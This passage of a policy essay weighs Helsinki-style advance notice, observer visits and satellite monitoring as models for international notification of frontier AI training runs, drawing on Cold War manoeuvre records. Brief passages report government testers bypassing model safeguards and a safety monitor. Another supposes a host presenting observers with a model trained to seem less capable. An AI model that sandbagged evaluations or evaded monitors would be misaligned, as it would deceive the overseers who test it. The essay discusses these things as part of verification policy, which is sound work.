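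In July, China's commerce ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). The day after the advisory, the ministry called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports its argument that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that Washington was applying a double standard to protect its lead. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

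Advance notice of a training run would not help a rival distil the model, since distillation requires access to the finished model. But officials in Washington believe that Chinese companies have already abused ordinary customer access, and they would be wary of volunteering any more information. They might also discount Chinese notices, because a modest run that uses American models' outputs could produce a stronger model than its FLOP count suggests. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of these outputs, partly to make up for scarce chips.

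Beijing also has reason to be cautious, because a notice that Moonshot AI was about to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP would give American officials a rough idea of how many advanced chips the company could use, and a reason to ask where it got them. Some Americans have said they want such information, in published remarks that Chinese officials can read. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, recently defended AI talks as a way to learn about China's successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

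These suspicions are a reason to ask for few details in a notice. Asking for the source of the training data, for instance, would help a recipient judge the coming model, but it would also restart the argument about distillation with every new run.

### Whether notice makes a rival hurry

Notices could also do harm by speeding up the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that when one developer announces a breakthrough, its competitors come under pressure to release something quickly and often cut their safety evaluations short. A government that learned of an unexpectedly large foreign run might press its own companies to do the same.

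Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that the United States had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and that President Eisenhower had put little emphasis on speed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the delayed American programme a priority, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. By contrast, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

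*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this objection. In a short, simplified race, falling behind led participants to make less safe choices. But this result came from exploratory analysis, and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it. The researchers also left transparency for later work, so the experiment did not test whether a notice would have the feared effect.

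A state might even announce a run to influence the race. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several reasons firms disclose progress, including to show strength and commitment and to drive out cautious competitors. A government could use notices of large runs in the same way, or exaggerate them.

One reply to this objection is that rivals often already know what a notice would reveal. Companies boast about their new data centres, and a foreign intelligence service can usually guess what a cluster of several hundred thousand chips is for. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the case for the clause, because a notice that adds too little information to provoke a rival probably adds too little to reassure it.

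The other reply is that ignorance also causes racing. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, by the time Americans discovered the error in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American total had passed 1,000 by 1965. Similarly, Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

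The missile case is an argument for better information, but not necessarily for unverified notices. The Soviet government had encouraged the false estimate, and one more statement from Moscow would not have corrected it. Uncertainty about the technology, rather than about the rival, may also restrain states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries choosing between racing and pausing. In that model, certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident front-runner to race.

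### What formal models say about transparency

Emery-Xu and colleagues also built a model of the problem. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, and

chance that state A wins = e^(*m* × *k*A) ÷ (e^(*m* × *k*A) + e^(*m* × *k*B)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Another number, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, which is how much a state minds its rival's success.

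If two states can see each other's capabilities, they take less care over safety the closer those capabilities are. In the extreme case where the slightest lead wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90 per cent chance.

In less decisive races, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy. In the paper's main numerical example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, this reverses when decisiveness, *m*, rises above 6. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. AI races may well be decisive enough to make openness more dangerous than secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and larger training runs often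 fit that description.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use different assumptions in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and reach a different result for bitter enemies. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that model, a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A state that learned it was far behind a hated rival might therefore take more risks instead of slowing down.

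Timing matters more in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once this risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If they find out slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind for a long time before its rival noticed. But faster detection does not always help, because when each firm has only moderate trust in the other, it can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first.

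In this model, it is useful for a state to learn that a rival has stopped training, but under the notification clause it learns only that a rival is about to start a run. It would have to infer a stop from the absence of notices. A state that announced 30 per cent of its runs could therefore hardly use that absence to prove that it had paused, since it might still be carrying out unannounced runs.

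In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms can change speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed, progress stays hidden for six months, and the firms have an understanding that they will keep pace with safety research. A firm that breaks the understanding can gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival sees anything. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the understanding survives only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is very low, the firms race regardless of how much they can see of each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their internal progress, which would reveal far more than a notice of a training run's size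 and dates.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a still more open arrangement, in which labs publish all their findings about capabilities immediately. In an illustrative calibration, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research effort would stretch this to 69 months. Immediate publication would slow the labs to the same pace without the rule, because none of them could then get ahead. Notices would not have this effect, since they contain no findings. Gan also argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but leaves each company as much to gain from speed as before.

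None of these models includes notice of a planned run. In them, "transparency" means knowing a rival's capabilities, its decision to stop or its research results, and a planned FLOP count is a poor substitute for any of these. The models therefore give little support to the idea that notice alone would slow a race, and they do not establish that it would make one much worse. The danger of worsening a race is greatest when two states are nearly level and one of them announces a surprisingly large run.

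### What a recipient can do in 21 days

Three weeks' notice gave a European army time to find out which of its neighbour's units were leaving their barracks, raise the readiness of its own forces and be watching when the manoeuvre began.

An AI run becomes dangerous later, once the model is finished. In the example from the first section, other states would have about 108 days between the notice and the finished model, or fewer than 40 if the developer had five times as many chips. They could use the 21 days before the run to compare the notice with their own intelligence and prepare questions, but they could not build a data centre or negotiate an agreement in that time. A rival with a large cluster could, however, bring forward a run it was already planning. If the states have no way to discuss the notice, this may be the rival's most practical response, and it is the one predicted in the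 racing objection.

The clause gives recipients no right to an answer. A government could ask whether the model would have internet access during training, and the notifying government could ignore the question without breaking its promise. Other Cold War agreements went further. The 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set up regular consultations, as Horowitz and Scharre note, and the Vienna Document of 1990 let a state ask about another's unusual military activity and expect a reply within 48 hours.

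An AI clause could give recipients seven days to send written questions and the notifying state seven more to answer them, which would leave a week before the run. Recipients could not veto the run, but they might ask which tests will be completed before the developer's staff use the model, and whom to call if an agent escapes. The answers could be evasive, and companies would have to help write them, but governments could at least ask about a notice instead of only reacting to it.

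A longer notice period would be less useful. Developers often settle a run's size late, so a 60-day rule would produce many provisional notices and corrections. It would be better to keep the 21 days and require a second message when the run ends, giving its actual size and dates. Recipients could then compare the plan with the reported result and begin to judge how much to rely on the next notice, or on the absence of one.

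## Observers by invitation and monitoring from outside

The same government would send both the notice of a training run and the message at its end, so comparing the two would test little more than that government's consistency. To learn more, other states would have to observe something themselves. Under the 1975 rules, they could attend a manoeuvre as guests or watch it from outside.

The 1975 Final Act let the host state decide whether to invite observers, whom to invite and what they saw. It did not link invitations to notices, so a state could announce a manoeuvre and invite nobody. The European states adopted inspection by right only in 1986. This lets a suspicious state demand access that the host would rather refuse.

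### Guests at manoeuvres, 1975 to 1979

By February 1979, according to NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures*, NATO states had invited observers to nine of their thirteen large manoeuvres and Warsaw Pact states to five of their nine. One more Warsaw Pact invitation would have made the proportions nearly equal. The two sides differed far more in how they treated the observers.

NATO reported that observers at Western manoeuvres received detailed briefings, visited fixed and mobile observation posts, spoke to the troops and used binoculars and sometimes cameras. Some had 40 hours to observe. Eastern hosts often allowed only a few hours, gave poor briefings and did not let observers move freely. They also staged demonstrations in place of real exercise activity. Observers therefore left without clearly understanding the manoeuvre's purpose, which was the main thing they had come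 to learn.

The hosts also chose carefully which states to invite. The House Committee on International Relations' *First Semiannual Report by the President to the Commission* (1976) lists the invitations for two Soviet manoeuvres. Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia went to Kavkaz, near the Turkish border, in January 1976. Finland, East Germany, Norway, Poland and Sweden went to Sever, in the Leningrad military district, that June. Most were nearby states, and neither list included the United States or West Germany. NATO thought this might reflect an earlier Soviet argument that only neighbours needed reassurance.

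For two years the Warsaw Pact also stayed away from NATO's manoeuvres. West Germany invited every signatory to one in the autumn of 1975, and observers came from eight allied and seven neutral countries but none from the Warsaw Pact. NATO suspected that Eastern governments did not want to seem to endorse exercises they attacked in their propaganda. The Soviet Union accepted its first invitation in the second half of 1977, and at about the same time began to invite more countries to its own manoeuvres and to treat observers somewhat better.

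All this is one side's account, from a confidential draft written to help the allies prepare their positions. At least one statement in it is doubtful. NATO says Romania never accepted an invitation to a manoeuvre, but according to the American report, Romania accepted one to Kavkaz and sent an observer to Switzerland in November 1975.

The Western criticism of Warsaw Pact hosts has some support from outside the two alliances. At a colloquium in Belgrade in May 1977, the Yugoslav scholar Ljubivoje Aćimović said the system worked fairly well on the whole, but reported complaints that some observers had no adequate chance to do their job (*The Belgrade Meeting within the Follow-up of the CSCE*, Acimovic, Birnbaum and colleagues, 1977). He did not name the hosts, and he wanted the signatories to write a code of conduct for such visits. NATO reported that neutral delegations, especially the Swiss,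 repeated the Western criticism at the review meeting that autumn.

The East German and Polish delegations also had a complaint. NATO states invited only representatives accredited in Bonn to manoeuvres in West Germany, and the two delegations argued that a state should be able to send an officer whether or not it had a military attaché there. The Soviet delegation described in detail how it had treated observers at the 1977 Carpathia manoeuvre, but NATO's study doesn't include those details. When Western delegations proposed minimum standards for visits, the Eastern ones replied, correctly, that the text of the Final Act left these matters to the host.

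The improvement after 1977 did not last. Hansard records that the Soviet Union gave notice of an exercise in East Germany in July 1978 but said it would invite no observers. John Stanley, a British defence minister, later told Parliament that the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979, and that his ministry had sent three observers in total to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres since Helsinki (Hansard, 1984).

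### Watching armies without an invitation

Poor access for observers mattered less because states had other ways to check a notice. NATO's members had sought measures that let them confirm compliance without elaborate verification. A Helsinki notice gave an area, dates and a number of troops, and large numbers of troops in the field are hard to hide.

National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other remote methods a state uses to monitor another without needing its permission. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's. Satellites could photograph tanks leaving their depots and tents going up on a training ground. American satellites at first dropped their film to earth in capsules, so a picture might be weeks old when analysts saw it, but from the end of 1976 a new type sent its images down by radio.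 Listening stations could also pick up the radio traffic a large formation needs to coordinate its units.

People on the ground saw some of what satellites missed. Military attachés travelled where their hosts let them, and agreements from the 1940s allowed small American, British and French missions to drive around much of East Germany. An officer beside a road could count vehicles when cloud blocked a satellite's view.

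These methods had limits. The Soviet Union said Kavkaz and Sever each involved "about 25,000" men, and no satellite could have shown whether the true figure was 24,000 or 26,000. Photographs also could not show what the commanders intended. Smaller states had no reconnaissance satellites, so an invitation was more useful to Finland or Yugoslavia than to the United States. But a superpower could at least tell whether an army was in its barracks or in the field, and whether it went home on the announced day.

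### Watching data centres

Satellite monitoring is no longer confined to superpowers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and coarser images are free. Without any spy satellites, Epoch AI covers 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power (the electricity available to the computers). In late November 2026, it reported that the largest by that measure was a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

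Big sites are easy to recognise because they have to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts look for three things together: cooling equipment with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then estimate the number of chips in two steps:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

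number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × an allowance for the rest of the equipment).

The second allowance is 1.74 for many types of chip, so a site with 170 megawatts of IT power would hold about 98,000 chips if each drew 1,000 watts, or about 140,000 if each drew 700 watts. Analysts usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought.

Epoch expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. At one of Google's buildings in Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. For a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

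Satellite images can also be used to check companies' claims. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. The structures seem to have been nearing completion only in August, unless Khazna meant something else by "complete". At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, pictures taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, while the company had permits for 15.

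Both cases concern construction. Once a data centre is finished, its exterior hardly changes, and the Federation of American Scientists considers images much less suitable for monitoring activity there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, shows how little evidence analysts have. They judged that a building was operating because the images showed coloured smears left by moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the site at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States.

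At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 81,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or between 26 and 50 days if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4. Horinger could therefore carry out a run covered by the illustrative clause, but its fans would run in much the same way if it spent those weeks answering customers' questions. Epoch doesn't name a model or a purpose for the site.

DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another planned site in Inner Mongolia to run finished models for users, and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). That information came from people familiar with the project. A photograph could not have shown it, and DeepSeek could change its plans without altering the building.

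An official who found a busy cluster would not necessarily even know which company to ask about, because companies rent computing power from one another, often under secret terms. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks the user of a site owned by Google as speculative.

Other kinds of evidence have similar gaps. Chip sales set an upper limit on how much computing a country or company can do. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the world's AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* traces that figure to financial reports and analysts' estimates. But shipment records don't show what the buyer will run. Job advertisements may show that a company is building a team for reinforcement learning or for a new cluster, but the company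 may advertise months before a run starts and keep the same staff for several runs.

No one has located all the data centres. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are American. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

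A government's intelligence services can learn more than Epoch because they can intercept messages, break into networks and recruit employees. Any of these might reveal what a cluster is training, but success depends on luck and skill. A satellite in 1976 photographed the notified military maneuvers themselves, whereas a satellite picture of an AI site shows the data center rather than the training run. Under the illustrative clause, outside monitoring can test whether a declared run is physically possible at a known site, but it cannot confirm the developer, the purpose or the dates.

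### What a host could show its guests

An invited observer could see some of what satellites miss. The simplest visit would be a tour of the data centre. In one common design each rack holds 72 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips fills about 1,400 racks. Visitors could count the racks in a day, open a few of their choice, and read the electricity meter. This would give them a much better estimate of the site's capacity than Epoch's, but it wouldn't show them what the chips were computing.

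The host could add records showing when the run started, how many chips it used and how much computation it had completed. Engineers could first remove anything about the model's design. A determined host could forge the records, since they would be its own. But by providing them, the host would commit itself to detailed claims that later evidence could contradict, as the pictures of Ajman contradicted the announcement about the steel.

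Visitors could also watch a safety evaluation, such as an attempt to get the model to help with a cyberattack. This is more directly relevant than a tour to the fear that a rival is building something it cannot control. But it is also the easiest visit to stage-manage, because the host would know the questions beforehand and could rehearse, much as Eastern armies prepared demonstrations. As a safeguard, the visitors could choose on the day which of the developer's listed tests to run.

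The most informative offer would be to let observers test the finished model. Some developers already offer this to government institutes, though after training and mostly to their own government or an ally.

In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has renegotiated these to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By the May announcement, CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder.

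Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can find out what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. This is voluntary, like the rest of the arrangement. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that under the terms developers "may" provide such versions, so they are free to withhold them.

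The UK AI Security Institute has had similar access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let the institute's testers use versions of its models that do not refuse requests, and read the reasoning of an internal safety monitor while trying to bypass the monitor. The institute's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 also ran with cyber safeguards off.

In late 2024, the American and British institutes also published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. The institutes warned that their testing time had been limited and that their findings were preliminary. In another joint exercise that year, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1. They did not need special access because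 Meta had already published the model's weights.

As publicly described, all this access is to models and their safeguards, not to the clusters that trained them or the records of the training runs. The institutes can therefore report on what a model does, but their work would not confirm the training run's size and dates given in a Helsinki-style notice.

The bigger weakness of these examples as precedents is the choice of guests. Britain and the United States have shared secrets since the Second World War, so a British test of an American model does little to reassure China, just as a Bulgarian officer's presence at Kavkaz did little to reassure West Germany. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the new American agreements allow testing in classified environments. Some of that work will therefore be even less visible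 abroad, and a rival would learn from it only what Washington chose to publish.

A developer that lets a rival's officials test its model could limit how much it gives away by capping the number of exchanges. Anthropic's accusations of distillation concerned millions of exchanges with Claude, while a visiting team could do useful safety tests with a few thousand, typed on the host's machines while the host watched. To avoid revealing their own worries, the visitors could use tests that both sides had already seen, although this would make it easier for the host to prepare.

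Observers would also need some assurance that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart count this among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's AI. A host could connect observers to an older model, or to a version trained to seem less capable. Technical methods might eventually rule this out, but a Helsinki-style invitation does not provide for them.

If inviting observers stayed optional, states could still adopt Aćimović's idea of a code of conduct. No state would have to open a site, but any host that invited observers would promise them at least one full day, a count of the chips, a meeting with the engineers and a choice among the listed tests. A similar code would have prevented the worst of the Eastern visits.

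### A visit to the wrong run

Suppose a government announces a commercial training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and invites officials from a rival country to see it. The developer gives them three days at the site, where they count 100,000 chips and watch several safety tests. Everything they see is genuine, but in another province a military contractor is training a cyberattack model that the government has not announced.

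*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks: checking that declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are, and establishing that there are no undeclared uses, at either known or hidden data centres. In this example, the visitors have made some progress on the first task and almost none on the second. The paper treats satellite images and other open sources as supplements to stronger methods on both.

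The visit narrows the second problem more if the country has fewer chips. If it has 500,000, the visitors have accounted for 100,000 of them, and the other 400,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week. If it has 150,000, the remaining 50,000 would need 58 days for the same run. But outsiders know the total only roughly. If their estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a country thought to have 150,000 chips might have as few as 107,000 or as many as 210,000. The chips left over would need more than a year for the hidden run at the low end, and less than four weeks at the high end.

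The visit also covers only three days. After the observers leave, the developer could stop the commercial run and hand the cluster to the military contractor, and the site would look the same from above.

The visit would still be useful. The rival would know that the announced run existed and that a cluster of roughly the right size was working when its officials were there, whereas a notice alone could have been false. The officials would also have met the engineers responsible and seen what a normal run looks like, which might help them recognise an abnormal one. If the rival later discovered the military run, the host could not claim to have misunderstood what the clause covered, because it had already applied the clause correctly in front of witnesses.

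The visitors' own government could draw too broad a conclusion from the visit. Officials who have spent three days with helpful engineers may come home believing they understand the country's AI programme after seeing only one building. Their report should give the site, the number of chips, the dates of the visit and the tests they watched, and leave assessment of the rest of the country to the intelligence services.

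## Compliance with the letter of the rules

A state can keep a promise to give notice and still tell its neighbours very little. In April 1976 Hungary announced an exercise of 10,000 troops one day before it began, and that September it announced another, of 15,000, on the day it began. Neither notice contained much information. Hungary had still broken no promise, because the Final Act did not require notice of exercises that small.

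Minimal compliance means doing exactly what the text requires while withholding the details that would make the notification informative. It differs from a violation, in which the state omits something the text requires, and from threshold gaming, in which the state splits or renames the activity to escape the rule. Other governments can protest a violation, but a state that complies minimally can answer every complaint by pointing to the text.

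### The notices from 1975 to 1984

According to Hansard (1978), the British defence secretary said in March 1978 that NATO states had announced seven manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, Warsaw Pact states six and a non-aligned country one. By February 1979 NATO put the totals at thirteen for its own members and nine for the Warsaw Pact. Of those nine, the Soviet Union had announced seven alone and one jointly with Czechoslovakia, and Poland had announced one. NATO judged that the signatories had given notice of every manoeuvre above the threshold.

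Warsaw Pact states gave at least seven more notices by mid-1984, for a total of at least sixteen in nine years. These included notices of the Soviet exercise Neman in July 1979, recorded in Hansard, and of the three Soviet exercises of 1983. Very large exercises were uncommon. In 1989, Blackwill and Legro counted only five Warsaw Pact exercises of 50,000 troops or more since the start of the decade.

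According to NATO's study, Warsaw Pact states "strictly follow the letter" of the rules. They gave the minimum 21 days' notice, while NATO states sometimes gave 24 to 34 days. Western notices also described air and naval support and links with other exercises, but Eastern notices gave much less detail. NATO members had announced fifteen smaller exercises that did not require notice. The only Warsaw Pact state to announce any was Hungary, with two.

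The contrast had exceptions. Switzerland refused to announce its smaller exercises, citing security. The Soviet Union announced a manoeuvre in the Caucasus in September 1978, outside the area the rule covered. An American diplomatic cable published by Unredacted (2014) suggests that the first two exercises Moscow announced may have had fewer than 25,000 troops, and that Moscow announced them to improve its record.

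In September 1986, as the states were replacing the 1975 rules, the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* gave a much harsher verdict, describing compliance over the previous decade as "spotty to non-existent". The newspaper was judging the whole programme, including invitations to observers, whereas NATO's favourable judgement covered only whether notices had arrived. On that narrower question NATO's evidence is better, although its judgement came before the two hardest cases. The newspaper also called the rule "voluntary", but SIPRI's *Conventional Arms Control in Europe* notes that states in practice understood notice above 25,000 troops as an obligation.

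### Poland in December 1980

In the autumn of 1980 the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule in Poland, and Western governments feared a Soviet invasion. On 3 December the chief of the Czechoslovak general staff reported to his defence minister on a briefing by his Soviet counterpart, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, about exercises in Poland. Four or five Soviet divisions, two Czechoslovak, one East German and four Polish would take part. Blahník (1980) wrote in *Report of the Chief of the General Staff of the Czechoslovak Army* that the action would "probably be announced in accordance with the Helsinki Final Act", but with less than 21 days' notice.

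In the first phase, each division would train in its own country for two or three days. A division at the time had roughly 10,000 soldiers, so Moscow could have argued that none of the separate exercises reached the threshold. The foreign divisions would then cross into Poland on an order from the Soviet general staff.

Even the late notice might have complied with the Final Act, which made an exception for manoeuvres arranged at short notice. Ogarkov said that the exercise was "merely prepared" and that political leaders would decide whether and when to hold it. Moscow could have claimed that it had nothing to announce until they decided. This would have been a poor excuse, because the planners had already chosen the divisions and drawn their routes on maps. But other states had no way under the Final Act to disprove it.

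Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December, and the divisions did not move into Poland. Nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have sent the notice or what it would have contained. The plan shows that Soviet officers took the rule into account even for an operation that might have become an invasion. But they seem to have treated it as paperwork rather than as a reason to warn anyone in good time.

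Soviet forces continued to exercise around Poland in the following months. Blackwill and Legro group the large Soviet exercises during the Polish crisis with those before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, as ways to intimidate an ally or prepare to intervene. NATO (1981) reported in May that, on the available evidence, the Soviet activities around Poland did not require notice. The Soviet Union could therefore put military pressure on Poland for months without breaking the firmest military promise in the Final Act.

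### Zapad-81

On 14 August 1981 the Soviet Union announced an exercise in its western districts that would start on 4 September, exactly 21 days later. The exercise was Zapad-81. SIPRI's *The CSCE and a European disarmament conference* lists every notice that states gave that year, so readers can compare the Soviet notice with those for Certain Encounter, a NATO exercise held in West Germany the same month.

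| Item required by the Final Act | Zapad-81 | Certain Encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Name, if any | Missing | Certain Encounter |
| General purpose | Better co-operation between branches of the armed forces | Training in combat operations and co-operation between major NATO units |
| States taking part | Soviet Union | United States, West Germany and Britain |
| Type of forces | Staffs and units of different branches | Four divisions and a brigade, each named, with air support |
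| Number of troops | Missing | About 70,000 |
| Area | Two military districts and the Baltic Sea | An area marked out by four towns |
| Dates | 4 to 12 September | 14 to 23 September, plus the dates when troops would be away from barracks |

The omission of the number of troops mattered much more than the omission of the name. Soviet press reports suggested that about 100,000 troops took part, according to Hansard (1982), which would be four times the notification threshold. The description of the forces was too general for a reader to estimate their number. Western diplomats asked the foreign and defence ministries in Moscow for the missing details, but NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) called their enquiries "fruitless".

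The Final Act required notices to give the number of troops, so omitting it was a violation rather than minimal compliance. A Spanish notice from the same autumn is a clearer example of minimal compliance. Spain stated that the purpose of Crisex 81, an exercise with American forces, was to train the participating units, and that these came from the two countries' ground, naval and air forces. This description was as uninformative as the Soviet one, but Spain met the requirement by also giving a total of 32,200 troops.

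SIPRI's list contains another small lapse. Canada announced its part in a 48,000-troop West German exercise 20 days ahead, one day late. West Germany had announced the exercise on time, so nobody lost any information.

Western criticism of the Zapad-81 notice hardened slowly. In November 1981 NATO recorded a "controversy" about whether the notice was complete. The following February the British government told Parliament that the notice lacked details specified in the Final Act. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated its political commitment (Reagan Library, 1984). The report kept this finding separate from violations of legal obligations. In February 1985 Reagan reaffirmed the finding in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* and demanded that Moscow honour both the "letter and intent" of its commitments.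 Another report that December repeated the charge (Reagan Library, 1987).

The United States imposed no specific penalty for the Helsinki violation. It said it would press for explanations and corrective action through diplomatic channels, and in 1985 it complained that the Soviet Union had provided neither to its satisfaction.

Later notices did include troop numbers. In September 1982 the Warsaw Pact held Shield 82 in Bulgaria. The notice came 21 days ahead (NATO, 1982) and gave a total of about 60,000 troops (Hansard, 1983), but the original version left out which countries would take part and what types of forces they would send. On 6 June 1984 the Soviet Union gave 22 days' notice of another exercise with 60,000 troops (Hansard, 1984). A minister later said it was the only notified exercise above 50,000 troops that took place even partly in East Germany (Hansard, 1987).

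The criticism may have had some effect. But Zapad-81 also took place next to Poland at the height of the crisis there, so Moscow may have had a reason to hide its size that did not apply in 1982 or 1984. The notices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Failure in a crisis, or a standard for naming omissions

On one reading, the rules failed when they were needed. In quiet years the Soviet Union announced exercises that caused little concern. When Western governments feared an invasion of Poland, the Soviet Union planned to give late notice of one exercise and did not state the size of another in its notice. NATO had already conceded in 1979 that the measures could probably do little to resolve a crisis.

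Darilek's chapter in SIPRI's *Conventional Arms Control in Europe* says that proper notice can help a state intimidate its neighbours, because an exercise that follows the agreed procedure looks legitimate. He argues that in a developing crisis, other states would be suspicious of any message sent this way. He was writing about the 1986 rules, so his objection applies more strongly to the looser rules of 1975.

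Others could answer that the rules gave governments a standard for identifying what a notification left out. A Western diplomat who asked how many troops were involved in Zapad-81 could point out that Moscow had agreed to supply that number. Without the rules, the Soviet Union could have held the exercise without announcing anything, and the diplomat would have had no particular right to an answer.

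Reagan's 1984 report offers some support for this view. It covered seven issues and qualified several findings with words such as "probable" or "likely", because those findings depended on disputed intelligence about missiles and nuclear tests. The finding on Zapad-81 had no such qualification. An official could establish the omission just by comparing the Soviet notice with the Final Act, but needed some outside evidence to prove that the exercise exceeded 25,000 troops.

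Hughes's *Undermining a measure of confidence* provides the broadest evidence on how much such omissions mattered. It draws on declassified committee papers, American intelligence assessments, government reports and interviews, and finds that perceived breaches alarmed NATO more than the exercises themselves. These included breaches of the rules' spirit as well as their letter. NATO also watched what the exercises revealed about military capability and worried that one might turn into an invasion, but the forces on display did little to prompt a concerted response.

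One reason for caution is that some of the sources are reports by the NATO committee that reviewed compliance with the Final Act, and such a committee would naturally dwell on breaches. NATO also distrusted the Soviet Union before Zapad-81 because of Afghanistan and Poland, which may be partly why it found the missing number sinister. Canada's late notice also departed from the text but was hardly a sign of hostile intent.

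The first reading fits Poland, but the second fits Zapad-81 better. The standard worked when a state left out an item that the text listed. Other governments had nothing to cite when troops trained in separate groups, or when a state could say that it had not yet decided. The exact wording of each required item in an AI agreement therefore matters more than it might seem. A notice with little detail could also do harm. Hughes found that breaches of the spirit of the rules troubled NATO too, and American and Chinese officials already suspect each other enough to read a vague reply as evasion.

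### An AI notice that says almost nothing

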